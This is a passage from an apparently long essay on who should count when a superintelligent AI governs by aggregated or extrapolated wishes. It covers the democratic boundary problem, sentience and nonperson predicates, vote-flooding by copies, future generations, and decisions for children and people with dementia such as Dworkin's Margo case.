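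Political theorists call this the "boundary problem", and it also arises in ordinary politics. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius gives the example of Northern Ireland, where a unionist and an Irish nationalist can both be sincere democrats and still disagree about who should vote on its future. An old-style unionist might want a referendum in Northern Ireland alone, or in the whole United Kingdom. An Irish nationalist would call those boundaries arbitrary and might want the whole island to vote.

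In a pioneering 1983 paper on the problem, Frederick Whelan concluded that democratic theory cannot solve it. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, think this is too pessimistic. They argue that the endless chain of votes arises only if a decision counts as democratic when, and only when, an earlier democratic decision set its rules. They imagine a monarch who, just before he is forced to resign, gives everyone an equal chance to argue and vote. If the people then debate a matter and decide it unanimously, their decision seems democratic even though a monarch set the rules.

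Arrhenius reaches a similar view by separating democracy as a method of deciding from democracy as an ideal, such as a fair distribution of power. A group can't use the method to choose its own first members, but it can use the ideal to justify choosing some rather than others. A sysop's designers therefore need a reason for where they draw the boundary, but they don't need an earlier vote to authorize it.

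### Species, sentience, agency and being affected

The simplest boundary is species, which includes every living human and nobody else. It is easy to apply today because there are hardly any borderline cases. It gets harder to apply once people upload their minds, since an uploaded person might have no human cells. Its defenders also need to explain why species matters in itself, rather than because of traits humans usually have, such as feelings or the ability to reason.

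Under a sentience test, any being that can feel counts. That includes hens and perhaps some future AI systems, but not an AI that plans brilliantly and feels nothing.

A test of agency includes beings that can form aims and act on reasons. *Defining the demos* (2012) defends this test by arguing that democracy is about the agency of the people, so only agents can have votes. Many beings with interests are not agents. A hen, for example, would have no vote, though voters might still have no right to hurt her. The paper therefore puts less weight on who decides and more on what anyone may permissibly do.

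Two further principles base a being's say on its relation to the decision. The *all-affected principle* gives a say to everyone a decision affects, and the *all-subjected principle* gives one to everyone a law binds. In a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024), Goodin argues that both would now extend the vote far beyond national borders. States affect people abroad through war and trade, and they claim the right to prosecute foreigners who forge their currency anywhere in the world. He contrasts this with Japan just before Commodore Perry's arrival, when the country was closed and its laws hardly affected anyone outside it.

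Under a sysop, as in closed Japan, every human would be both affected by the basic rules and subject to them, so disputes about borders would disappear. Disputes about which kinds of beings count would remain, and these principles don't settle them. A sysop's rules work like laws of physics and constrain rocks as much as people, so being constrained by them can't be enough to qualify for a vote. In *The Democratic Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence?*, Beckman and Rosenberg (2022) ask whether an AI could ever take part, and they consider agency and *patiency* (being a moral patient) as well as being affected and being subject.

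| | A hen | An uploaded woman | An AI that plans but feels nothing | Someone born in 2150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living human | No | Disputed | No | Not yet |
| Sentient | Very probably | Disputed | No | Not yet |
| Agent | On most accounts, no | Yes | Yes | Not yet |
| Affected | Yes | Yes | Only if it has interests | Yes |

A being can also have a say without having a vote. Fung and Gray state the all-affected principle as the claim that people affected by a decision should be able to *influence* it, and a being that cannot vote might have influence through someone who speaks for it.

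### Why sentience is hard to test

People use the word "sentience" in two ways. In the broad sense, a being is sentient if it has any experience at all, even if it only sees colours. In the narrow sense, it is sentient only if some of its experiences feel good or bad. An AI that saw colours but felt nothing good or bad would be sentient only in the broad sense. It could not suffer, so the narrow sense is the better guide to which beings to protect.

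Researchers also disagree about what produces experience, and two leading theories have different implications for uploads. According to *global neuronal workspace theory*, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of its systems at once, including those for memory, speech and planning. A computer that broadcast information in the same way could be conscious too. According to *integrated information theory*, consciousness depends on how strongly the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole. Conventional computer chips have very little of this integration, even when they run a perfect simulation of a brain. If this theory is right, people who upload permanently stop having experiences, and the trillions of citizens in Egan's polises feel nothing.

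The Cogitate Consortium tested the two theories against each other and published the results in *Nature* in 2025. Supporters of each theory agreed in advance on what it predicted, and researchers committed to neither theory ran the experiments. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded their brain activity with scanners that track blood flow, sensors that detect magnetic fields or, in patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull.

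Integrated information theory predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last as long as the image did, and that areas there would stay in synchrony. The activity did last, but the researchers didn't find lasting synchrony. Workspace theory predicted that areas at the front would carry information about what the person saw, with a burst of activity when the image appeared and another when it vanished. These areas did carry information about the type of image, but less about some other features, and the second burst was mostly missing. Both theories got some predictions right but got important ones wrong. Even if one theory had clearly won, applying it to hens or computers would have required a large extrapolation, because they work differently from humans and the participants were all humans looking at clearly visible pictures.

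Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, offer a way to assess AI systems for consciousness without choosing one theory of it. They assume that running the right computations is enough for consciousness, which integrated information theory denies. From several theories that fit this assumption, they derive 14 "indicator properties", such as a limited-capacity workspace whose contents are available to all of the system's specialised parts. They then look for these indicators in how an AI is built and how it works. The more it has, the more seriously they take the possibility that it is conscious. They don't rely on what the AI says about itself, because a model trained on human writing will talk about feelings whether or not it has any.

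"Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence" (2023) assessed AI systems for indicators of consciousness drawn from scientific theories. It found no strong candidates among the systems it examined, but identified no obvious technical barrier to building one that had the indicators. The method gives a degree of confidence that depends on how far one trusts those theories. The indicators concern consciousness in the broad sense, so an AI might have many of them and still be unable to suffer.

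Behaviour is no more reliable as a guide to sentience. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) describes an AI that controls a virtual animal and gets a negative reward whenever the animal's damage sensors fire. The AI would learn to cradle an injured limb and look for virtual painkillers, and biologists treat such behaviour as a sign of pain in real animals. Bostrom and Shulman accept that the AI might still lack some internal feature that pain requires. They think integrated information theory is wrong because it allows a system to be highly conscious without any of the usual psychology of consciousness. They also think a good enough copy of a human brain on a computer would be conscious. All their propositions are tentative.

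A sysop will have to act before researchers agree on which beings are sentient. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* proposes counting every being that has a non-negligible chance of being sentient, because some chance of harm is worse than none. That threshold is sensible for protection, since sparing a robot that turns out to feel nothing wastes very little. It is dangerous for deciding who belongs to the constituency, because if ten billion such robots get votes, whoever built them controls the common rules.

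### Certifying what is not a person

The AI could harm sentient beings inside its own computations before anybody votes. Yudkowsky argues in *Nonperson Predicates* that an AI trying to predict people accurately may build models so detailed that they are people. A model of Yudkowsky need not be the same person as him, but if it predicts him well, it will say it is conscious when asked, for much the same reasons he does. The AI might also try many models of each person and delete those that predict badly. With a thousand models for each of eight billion people, that could mean nearly eight trillion deaths.

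CEV carries a high risk of mindcrime, Bostrom's term for moral harm that an AI does through its own thinking, because it depends on predictions about billions of people. Arbital's *Mindcrime* describes other ways it could happen. The AI might simulate alien civilisations, or run conscious versions of itself while considering how to improve. The most efficient design for one of its parts might have a mind. Even reading a toaster oven's instructions involves some modelling of the person who wrote them.

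Yudkowsky's safeguard is a *nonperson predicate*, a test that gives a 0 only to processes that are definitely not people and a 1 to any that might be. Every person must get a 1, but other things may get one too. If a model of a thermostat gets a 1, the AI loses a useful model, but nobody gets hurt. Designers therefore need only some reliable signs that consciousness is absent, not a full theory of it. They can also use several tests together, and a 0 from any of them is enough to let the process run.

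A test that flags every program as a possible person would never miss one, but it would forbid the AI to compute anything. A useful test has to pass some models that are good enough to predict people, and Arbital explains why that is hard. No broad class of programs is sure to be free of people. Even a model of gravity could in principle contain a person, because an enormous system of orbiting bodies could work as a computer that runs one. An AI searching for the best human model that the test allows is also unusually likely to find a person the test has missed. And if the test examines a complicated program by simulating parts of it, the test itself might create a person.

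When a commenter suggested letting the AI solve this problem, Yudkowsky replied that the AI would then have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious. A commenter on Arbital considers this worry exaggerated, arguing that an AI needs only a crude understanding of Yudkowsky to predict that he would object to a literal simulation of himself, and that it could ask people about doubtful cases. Yudkowsky answers that learning to predict his views on a deep philosophical question like this might already involve simulating trillions of versions of him. The Arbital commenter's method would prevent the most obvious harms. Whether it is enough depends on how much of the AI's useful work falls among the doubtful cases, and nobody can tell that before seeing how such an AI works.

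Some of these difficulties don't arise in choosing whose wishes the AI extrapolates. Yudkowsky notes that this group need not match the group of beings the AI considers sentient. Designers could specify the first group by pointing to living humans, and leave the AI to discover which other beings can feel.

### Living humans or every sentient being

CEV does start from living humans, who can extend membership if their extrapolated wishes favour it. Arbital gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals at the start:

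1. People may be wrong to think that mammals matter. If they are right, their extrapolated wishes will protect mammals anyway, while if they are wrong, giving mammals votes could make the mistake permanent.
2. Extrapolated animals might want terrible things. They might outvote humans and choose a world in which they become god-emperors who rule over other, suffering animals.
3. People who care about animals would gain from giving animals votes, because they could then get what they want without spending any of their own influence. People who don't care about animals have no reason to accept that.

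The argument depends mostly on the third reason because, as Arbital admits, the first two would equally justify extrapolating only the people who build the AI. If the builders ought to include everyone else, their own extrapolated wishes would lead to that anyway, and everyone else might turn out to want terrible things.

Arbital's case against counting animals depends on what people can agree to. Animals aren't helping to build the AI and won't fight over it, so "everyone alive now" is a simple boundary that rival humans could settle on. A commenter doubts that it is the only natural one. Others could argue for counting every creature whose volition the AI can extrapolate, everyone who has ever lived, or future generations, and the rich could argue for weights that match their present influence. The boundary also includes people in uncontacted tribes, who are no more able than a chimpanzee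 to support or oppose the project.

Moret thinks fairness requires including animals too. His alternative, *sentientist coherent extrapolated volition*, would extrapolate the wishes of all sentient beings, present and future. He compares CEV to a version that extrapolates only men. Extrapolated men might well decide to treat women as equals, but few people would think that justifies leaving women out. Under CEV, animals depend on extrapolated humans in the same way. Moret thinks animals are in a worse position than the women in this example, because people tend to care less about beings unlike themselves and already cause farmed animals immense suffering for a small gain in taste.

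Moret also argues from the scale of the suffering that could result. An AI that served only humans might spread wildlife to other planets because people enjoy nature, or run simulations of Earth's past detailed enough to contain suffering animals. Digital minds are easy to copy and wild animals reproduce without supervision, so suffering could spread with little effort. A large population of suffering humans would be harder to maintain, because they would try to take control, improve their lives or stop having children. Moret concludes that even a small chance of suffering on this scale is a very strong reason to count the victims' wishes directly.

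A defender of CEV can reply that a few people who strongly oppose cruelty could block it. That protects animals only if those people still care after extrapolation and everyone else would gain little from the cruelty. Arbital considers a case in which 90% of extrapolated people want to own and hurt artificial people, and enjoy ruling over them so much that their preference overrides the minority's.

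Moret answers the worry about terrible wishes by arguing that if predators' extrapolated wishes are violent, their victims' wishes count too, and the desire to escape unbearable suffering is probably the strongest any being can have. This is more convincing about suffering than about other matters. By a common estimate, about ten quintillion (10¹⁹) insects are alive. If each counted as much as a human, eight billion humans would have less than a billionth of the total weight. If each insect counted for only 1% of a human because it may not be sentient, humans would still have less than a ten-millionth. Moret's proposal protects victims because there are so many of them, but the same number would let them decide everything else. Giving different weights to different kinds of minds could prevent this, but it requires comparing Ann's units with an ant's, which is even harder than comparing them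 with Bob's.

It is also unclear what it would mean to extrapolate a squirrel's wishes. Moret points out that humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either, so in both cases the AI has to imagine a more capable mind. But when the AI works out what Fred would want if he knew more, it can add facts to concepts Fred already has. To work out what basic rules of society a squirrel would want, it must first give the squirrel language and some idea of the distant future. It could do this in many ways, and the answer may depend more on what it adds than on the squirrel. Moret grants that nobody knows what such wishes would be like, but argues that leaving animals out is the greater danger.

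Designers could instead protect animals without extrapolating their volition. A rule against cruelty would give a hen most of what she plausibly wants, and nobody would have to guess what she would want if she were wiser. Arrhenius mentions the possibility of proxies for animals and other beings who can't vote. A hen's proxy could have a say only on rules that affect hens, much as Goodin suggests that foreigners might vote only on the kinds of laws that affect them. But designers who write such a rule or choose the proxies put their own ethics into the AI. Still, the risk of imposing a mistaken rule against cruelty to animals seems small compared with the risk of having no such rule.

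Moret doesn't claim that anyone should try to implement his proposal. An AI that valued digital minds might create vast numbers of them and then fail to detect that they were suffering. The worst mistake would be one that reversed the AI's goal, so that it worked against the wishes of every sentient being. Trying to impose the proposal on people who strongly prefer CEV could also provoke a backlash that left animals worse off.

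### A billion copies

The boundary around living humans looks precise, but only as long as humans can't copy themselves. Suppose that ten people upload and each makes a billion copies, while the other eight billion people make none. If every copy gets a vote, the copies' share is

10 billion / (10 billion + 8 billion) ≈ 56%

and ten people's opinions win every majority vote. It takes only thirty doublings to get from one person to a billion, so at one doubling a day the takeover would last a month. An AI that adds up preferences with equal weights has the same problem without any voting, because it counts the same wishes a billion times. The ten wouldn't even need to copy themselves, since they could manufacture new minds that reliably supported their cause.

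Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must either regulate the creation of such minds or modify the rule of one person, one vote. Regulation would also keep a guaranteed income for everyone affordable. Enforcing the rules requires knowing what happens inside privately owned computers. Like the defenders of domains, Bostrom and Shulman suggest an AI inspector that reports only crimes, and they add that it could discard its memories of each inspection.

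Some people may still make copies illegally, and the copies will have done nothing wrong. Bostrom and Shulman would let the law limit these copies' political power, so that nobody has a reason to make them. This seems to conflict with two of their principles, which together hold that beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. They reply that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment. A hospital may give a scarce treatment to the younger of two patients, who will benefit more from it, without implying that the older one matters less.

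The reply works well for protection, since the law can limit a copy's vote and still forbid anyone to hurt it. But people also want votes so that others can't ignore them. Ten billion copies with almost no political power would depend on everyone else's goodwill, and Moret objects to animals being in that position.

Another solution is to divide the vote. When Ann makes a copy, she and the copy would get half a vote each, so she and all her copies would never have more than one vote in total. Copying would then bring no political advantage, and nobody would have to ban it. Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest, for other purposes, that closely related copies might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively.

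Dividing one vote among copies seems fair at first, when they agree about nearly everything. But after fifty years of separate lives, a billion people who disagree would still share one vote, while human identical twins have one each. The sysop could give copies larger votes as they grow apart, but it would need a way to measure their differences, and someone who wanted power could game that measure by making copies that differed in everything except their politics. A ban on unlicensed copying would avoid this problem but require more surveillance. Individual domains make the choice less urgent, because they leave fewer matters to a vote and each copy would need its own Minimum Living Space.

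A group can dominate a sum of preferences through the strength of its interests as well as its numbers. Bostrom and Shulman think some digital minds could be "super-beneficiaries", with much stronger interests than any human has. An AI that added up the raw strengths of everyone's interests would then serve them almost exclusively, even if there were only a few. Bostrom and Shulman compare three ways of dividing all resources: everything goes to humans, everything goes to super-beneficiaries, or super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%. Someone who wants to maximize total welfare should consider the third outcome about 99.99% as good as the second. An ordinary human might consider it more than 90% as good as the first, because 0.01% of the resources would still be enormous wealth. People on both sides should therefore give up some chance of getting everything in return for a better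 chance of the third outcome.

The argument is persuasive for people who mainly want good lives for themselves and their families, because 0.01% of the resources already gives them nearly everything they could use. It is less persuasive for someone who cares what happens to the other 99.99%, for example because she wants distant galaxies left empty or thinks that the super-beneficiaries feel nothing. The humans also need some assurance that the super-beneficiaries won't take the remaining 0.01%. A sysop could provide that assurance only if the super-beneficiaries didn't control the sysop.

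### People who do not exist yet

Arbital lets the extrapolated wishes of the people alive when the AI starts decide whether to include the dead and the unborn. If those wishes favour including the physicist Leo Szilard, who died in 1964, the AI can include him, and if not, he won't be alive to object. Bostrom and Shulman are somewhat more generous to the dead, and suggest that past generations might receive more than 1% of humanity's total allocation. Unlike Szilard, future people will have to live with the result.

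Moret would count future beings from the moment they exist, so the AI always follows the extrapolated wishes of the beings that exist at the time. He rejects the simpler rule of satisfying whoever will exist after the AI acts, because the AI could do very well under that rule by creating huge numbers of minds with easily satisfied wishes and ignoring everyone else. Under Moret's rule, the existing members decide which minds to create, knowing that the newcomers will count. This stops the AI from filling the constituency with minds that suit it, but a narrow majority of members might still add minds that share its wishes to make its advantage permanent. His rule therefore also needs a limit on copying.

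The newcomers also arrive too late to influence the decisions that created them, and counting their wishes in advance would not always help. Suppose one policy would lead to ten billion people who love crowded cities, and another to one billion people who love wilderness. Each population would vote for the policy that produced it, and only one population will exist. The sysop can't use the populations' wishes to choose between these policies, though both populations would object to a policy that left them with poisoned air.

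## When a person may decide for themselves: infants, children and impaired minds

A girl born on the day the sysop starts is a living human, so she is in the constituency under the simplest boundary. But she has no views on property or punishment, and nobody would let her run her own life until she is much older. Each of the three ways to govern a sysop needs a rule for people like her.

If the AI adds up preferences, it has to decide how to count a toddler who prefers sweets to vaccination. About 30% of all people are under 18, so their votes could easily decide the outcome. Letting parents report preferences on their children's behalf would give a couple with ten children six times the influence of a childless couple. If the AI extrapolates volitions, it has to decide what growing up means for an infant whose mind has barely begun to develop. If everyone gets a domain, a baby owns a share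 of the Solar System, and someone must manage that share until she can.

### What an infant would want

Yudkowsky uses infants to argue against an AI that serves each individual's extrapolated volition separately from the start. A six-month-old wants things like milk, warmth and familiar faces. Her genes and her parents will normally turn her into an adult, but that is not one of her aims. If the AI builds only on her present motives when it works out what she would want with more knowledge and faster thinking, the result might be what Yudkowsky calls a "super-infant", with great abilities and an infant's concerns. She might not want to grow up, and an AI that served only her volition would then help her avoid becoming a human adult, whatever her parents thought. He makes the same argument about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, who might not want what others would call rescue.

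The argument depends on what the AI adds to the baby when it extrapolates what she would want. If it imagined her growing up among parents and friends, she would become a woman who was glad to have grown up, but the super-infant might be just as glad that she hadn't. If each upbringing produces someone who approves of it, the AI can't use her later approval to choose between them.

Yudkowsky also considers the opposite view, that infants should go their own way and nobody else may judge their choice. People in the thirty-second century, who may know much stranger minds than super-infants, might hold this view. It avoids treating the human adult as the standard for every mind. But the infant never chose between the two lives. The AI would choose for her by increasing her intelligence before she had any other motives, which is as much an upbringing as sending her to school.

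Yudkowsky thinks the extrapolated majority may want to intervene, though he doesn't consider the moral answer obvious. He suggests that humanity might define a range of acceptable starting minds and require every other mind to grow into one of them. A six-year-old, for example, would have to grow into an 18-year-old before deciding what to become next. This would extend the idea of an age of majority to all minds, but someone would still have to decide which minds are acceptable.

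### The child's right to an open future

In 1980, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that a small child holds some adult rights "in trust", such as the right to choose a religion. She can't use these rights yet, but other people can already violate them. A two-month-old baby can't walk, but someone who cut off his legs would violate his right to walk down the pavement later. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) notes that the trustee protects these rights partly against the child herself. On this view, the AI must preserve certain choices for the adult the infant could become, even against the wishes of the infant or the majority.

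It is difficult to say which choices a child's right to an open future protects. Millum distinguishes three versions of the right in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*. The strong version protects every option an adult may choose, as far as feasible. No upbringing comes close to this, because an hour spent practicing the violin can't be spent on gymnastics. The moderate version protects a reasonable range of options, but Feinberg gives no method for choosing the range. The weak version protects only the child's development into someone able to choose.

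Millum (2025), in *No right to an open future*, also rejects Feinberg's arguments for such a right. Feinberg's example of cutting off a baby's legs is a poor guide to cases where a child loses only future options, because it injures the baby now. Respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If Amitabh says today that Bailu may borrow his pen, it doesn't matter that he would refuse tomorrow. An infant has no autonomy yet, so the duty to respect adults' choices doesn't by itself protect the choices she will make later. Millum concludes that a child's interests and other uncontroversial rights can justify whatever is sound in claims based on a right to an open future.

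Millum thinks the weak version would settle no serious dispute, because hardly anyone denies that children should become able to choose. This becomes disputed with an AI that could produce super-infants. But a super-infant might be perfectly able to choose, so the weak version may permit either upbringing. A defender of human upbringing could reply that a human adult can later ask to become a super-infant, while a super-infant who sees nothing good in human life will never ask to become human. If that is true, growing up as a human first leaves more choices open.

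### Reasoning matures before self-restraint

Psychologists have measured when ordinary children reach adult levels of some relevant abilities. In *Adolescents’ Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (2019), Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues tested more than 5,200 people aged 10 to 30 in cities in 11 countries across Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas.

The researchers measured the abilities behind reasoning by testing working memory, asking people to repeat strings of digits backwards, and counting how many words each person could produce in a minute. They measured self-restraint by asking people how well they resisted pressure from friends, testing whether they would wait for a larger reward, watching whether they learned to avoid losing decks in a card game, and timing how long they paused before their first move in a puzzle.

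Reasoning scores rose steeply until about 16 and then levelled off in every country except Jordan. Self-restraint kept rising through the twenties in the sample as a whole, but the countries differed more. In the United States it levelled off in the twenties, in Colombia it fell after the mid-twenties, and in Jordan and Kenya it showed no significant pattern with age. *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* describes an earlier study of more than 900 people that found a similar gap between reasoning and self-restraint.

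Icenogle and colleagues propose that the law let people decide for themselves from about 16 when they have time to think and nobody is pressing them, and from 18 or later when excitement or other people's influence may distort their judgement. The evidence supports having more than one legal age better than it supports any exact number. The researchers compared people of different ages instead of following the same people as they grew up, so differences in schooling between generations may have affected the results. Someone who does well on a test such as repeating digits backwards may also still know little about taxes or not care about other people's suffering.

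### Voting at 16

Most countries let people vote at 18. Austria lowered the age to 16 for national elections in 2007, and Brazil, Argentina, Ecuador and Malta also let 16-year-olds vote. Scotland and Wales allow it in elections to their own parliaments, and the British government announced in July 2025 that it would do the same for general elections. The lower of the two proposed ages should apply to voting, since voters have weeks to decide and mark their ballots in private, though campaigns try to excite them.

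In 2006, Tak Wing Chan and Matthew Clayton argued against lowering the voting age, partly because British 16- and 17-year-olds were less interested in politics and knew less about it than older people. But those teenagers could not vote, so they had less reason to follow politics. In *Voting at 16* (2012), Markus Wagner, David Johann and Sylvia Kritzinger studied Austrian teenagers who could vote. Turnout among under-18s was relatively low, but lack of ability or interest did not explain this, and they chose parties that matched their own views about as well as older voters did.

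This fits the claim, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* attributes to some defenders of those rights, that denying children rights helps keep them incapable of using them. The Austrian result is good evidence that voting at 16 does little harm in an ordinary election. It is weaker evidence about a single vote on permanent rules for everyone, because voters could not correct a mistake a few years later, as a national electorate can.

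### A birthday, a test or a growing vote

A fixed age is easy to apply, because a clerk needs only a birth certificate, and it leaves officials little room for favouritism. But it treats someone aged 17 years and 11 months very differently from someone two months older. Setting different ages for different decisions reduces this problem if the ages are consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of inconsistency, in which a young person may choose to die in the armed forces but may not refuse medical treatment. A fixed age also doesn't help with adults who lose abilities, because they remain above it.

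Another rule is to test each person for each decision. England and Wales do this for people with impaired minds under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. A person has capacity for a decision if she can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate her choice. Retaining the information briefly may be enough. Others must help her as far as they can, for example with pictures or simple words. They must assume that she has capacity until someone shows that an impairment of the mind or brain prevents her from doing one of these things, and an unwise choice isn't sufficient proof. A woman may therefore have the capacity to choose her lunch and her friends but not to sell her house, in which case others decide about the house in her best interests.

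A carer or doctor often applies the test on the spot. The law protects them if they took reasonable steps to check the person's capacity and reasonably believed that she lacked it and that they were acting in her best interests. The hardest part to judge is whether someone can "use or weigh" information. A patient who refuses a blood transfusion for religious reasons may fully understand the risk of death, yet a doctor who finds her reason absurd may conclude that she can't weigh that risk. Even this Act relies partly on a fixed age, because carers generally cannot use its powers over anyone under 16.

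The encyclopedia raises four objections to testing each person individually to decide their rights: the number of tests, disagreement about what to test, bias against some groups, and corruption. A superintelligence could handle billions of tests, and it need not take bribes. But people would still have to agree on what it should test, and they have reason to worry about bias, since officials in the American South used literacy tests for decades to stop Black citizens from voting. A sysop would also be judging the people whose instructions it is supposed to follow, and it would no longer have to answer any critic it found incapable.

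Under a third rule, a person's influence grows with maturity. Suppose everyone's vote rises evenly from 0 at birth to 1 at 18, so that a 12-year-old has two thirds of a vote. Children would then hold about 17% of all voting power, compared with 30% if they had full votes and none under an ordinary voting age. No one's status would change suddenly on a birthday. But this works only for influence that can be divided, such as a vote on the common rules. The decision whether a 12-year-old has an operation can't be divided, so there must also be a rule for when her guardian can overrule her.

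The AI could base the weight on measured maturity instead of age. *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index* reports tests of impulse control, risk-taking and emotional processing on 141 children, repeated three times between the ages of 11 and 18. The scores predicted a child's age to within about ten months. But maturity has several parts that develop separately. In *Ultrasonic bone age fractionates cognitive abilities in adolescence*, teenagers with more mature skeletons had better working memory than others of the same age, while older teenagers had better verbal ability. Which teenagers get more influence would therefore depend on how much someone decides each ability should count.

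Weighting votes by measured traits would also be hard to limit to children. If the AI gave more weight to people with more self-restraint, many 30-year-olds would get larger votes than 22-year-olds, and some teenagers would get larger votes than their grandparents. Yudkowsky strongly dislikes weighting volitions by wisdom and kindness, which he thinks "smacks of disenfranchisement". Designers could instead give a full vote to anyone who reaches a modest threshold, but adults who never reach it would still lose part of theirs. Yudkowsky expects coherent extrapolated volition to give people more direct control as their decisions come to match their volitions, until they can vote on outcomes themselves. This would also make a person's influence depend on the AI's measurement, in this case of how closely their decisions match their volitions.

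A guardian deciding for a child can try to choose what the child would choose if she were able, or what is best for her. The first approach is hard to apply to a newborn, who has made no earlier choices to go by. The philosopher Howard Cohen suggested letting children "borrow" an adult's abilities by taking advice. The encyclopedia objects that a child who can tell good advice from bad doesn't need an adviser, and one who can't will ignore good advice. This objection is too strong, because people often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have worked out alone. An AI could explain the options to each child for as long as she needed and let her decide whatever she then understood. Most six-year-olds could make many more decisions this way, but infants could not.

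### Margo's two selves

Unlike young children, who cannot yet decide for themselves, people with dementia formed wishes when they still could. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses a real patient with Alzheimer's disease, known as Margo. She read mystery novels without following the plot, kept painting nearly the same picture, and seemed remarkably happy. Dworkin asks what her doctors should do if, years earlier, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness should she develop Alzheimer's. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would cure, and she still enjoys every day.

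Dworkin thinks the doctors should follow the document. He distinguishes *experiential* interests, in enjoying things and avoiding pain, from *critical* interests, in living a life one considers good. Margo can no longer judge what makes her life as a whole good, but she could when she signed the document. Dworkin argues that respecting her autonomy includes following the decision she made then about how her life should end.

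The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that the doctors should give Margo the antibiotics. She argued that people who sign such documents often know little about life with dementia, and cannot change their minds once they have lost the relevant abilities. Many also care less than Dworkin supposes about giving their lives a consistent shape. Margo's present enjoyment is real, and she can no longer remember or understand the reasons for ending it. Dresser also asked whether someone whose memory and character have changed so much is still the person who signed.

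Dworkin is more persuasive when the patient is indifferent or miserable, because following the document then overrides little that she now wants. Dresser's view suits a happy patient like Margo better, but following it means that nobody can be sure of avoiding a life they dread. The question is harder when patients lose their abilities gradually, as many do. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that some people with Alzheimer's still have values, such as wanting to help others, even when they can't plan how to act on them. A guardian could act on those values for them.

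None of the three rules settles the case. Margo is over 18, so under a fixed age her present wishes would decide, even if she doesn't understand the question. A capacity test may show that somebody else must decide, but not whether that person should follow her past or present wishes. English law requires the person deciding to consider both, particularly any written statements, but does not rank one above the other. It also allows people to refuse treatment in advance, so a valid document might bind Margo's doctors. A graded weight could give some weight to both her past and present wishes, but the doctors must either give her the antibiotics or withhold them.

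The Dutch Supreme Court considered a harder case in 2020. A doctor had ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia, who had asked for euthanasia in writing but later gave conflicting signals about whether she wanted to die. The court held that a doctor may, under strict conditions, follow an earlier written request when the patient can no longer express her will.

A sysop that counts only present preferences would follow the happy Margo's wishes. Extrapolation gives a less clear answer. It seems to favour the earlier Margo, because restoring her memory and understanding would produce someone much like the woman who signed the document. But the sysop should also imagine the earlier Margo with more knowledge, including what her life with dementia is actually like, and she might then revoke the document.

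A superintelligence might be able to cure Alzheimer's, but Margo, who is happy with the disease, could refuse the injection. Once cured, she would approve of the cure, just as an adult who had an ordinary childhood is glad to have grown up. People who think infants should be left to follow their own wishes therefore have some reason to leave Margo as she is. Those who would make an infant grow up have an even stronger case for curing Margo, because she once had the mental abilities the cure would restore and made plans that depended on them.

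### When years stop measuring minds

Age is a useful rule for humans because they mature at roughly similar rates, but it would work poorly for minds that run on computers. Suppose Ann copies herself at 40. A day later, her copy remembers forty years of life but is one day old. Another mind might run 1,000 times as fast as a human brain and live through 18 years in less than a week.

| | Fixed age of 18, by calendar | Test for each decision | Weight by measured maturity |
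|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's copy, one day old | Must wait 18 years | Decides now | Full weight |
| Fast mind, after one week | Must wait 18 years | Probably decides now | Depends on what the AI measures |
| Margo | Decides | Decides only some matters | Reduced weight |
| Ann, after becoming a six-year-old | Decides | Decides few matters | Low weight |

If the rule counted the years a mind has lived through, the fast mind would not have to wait 18,000 years by its own clock. But someone could then raise a new generation of voters every week, whereas a calendar age would give everyone else 18 years to respond. Eighteen years alone in a computer may also teach a mind very little about living with others. The rule could count the years that copies remember, but a designer could give a new mind false memories of a long and wise life.

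A capacity test doesn't count years, so it handles honest copies and fast minds more easily. It can't show whether someone designed a mind to give the answers they wanted, because such a mind might understand and weigh information as well as anybody. A sysop could combine the two rules by letting new minds run their own affairs once they pass the test but making them wait to vote on the common rules.

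Adults might also choose to become children again. Yudkowsky treats this as a separate question from whether children must grow up. Suppose Ann, at 40, asks the sysop to turn her into a six-year-old without adult memories and to change her back after ten years. She understands the request, so she passes the test for it, and the sysop can keep her property in trust meanwhile. But if the sysop also stops her mind from maturing, she will still have the mind of a six-year-old at the end of the ten years and may not want to change back.

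Dworkin's argument supports carrying out the adult's plan, and Dresser's supports listening to the child. A rule that every child must eventually grow up would produce the outcome the adult Ann wanted, but it would apply even if she had asked to stay six for ever. Many ordinary six-year-olds say they don't want to grow up and then do so without anybody ordering it, but the sysop would have to change Ann deliberately, at the request of an adult she doesn't remember being.

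## Would extrapolated wishes agree, and would they still be ours?

Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI imagines a wiser version of each living person and acts where these versions agree. They may not agree about much, and if they do, it isn't obvious why the people now living should accept the result. A person and their wiser version may want different things, just as Ann at 40 and Ann as a permanent six-year-old do, although they are in some sense the same person. Either problem can occur without the other, since the wiser versions could agree perfectly on wishes that living people don't recognise as their own, or have wishes that people do recognise but that are incompatible with each other.

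### Why wishes might converge

Yudkowsky expects extrapolation to weaken several kinds of disagreement. Some people disagree because they have made different guesses about the facts, so knowing more would bring them together. Some have reasoned badly and would see their mistakes if they thought for longer. Others act on impulses that would matter less if they were the people they wished to be, or on desires they would not want the AI to count.

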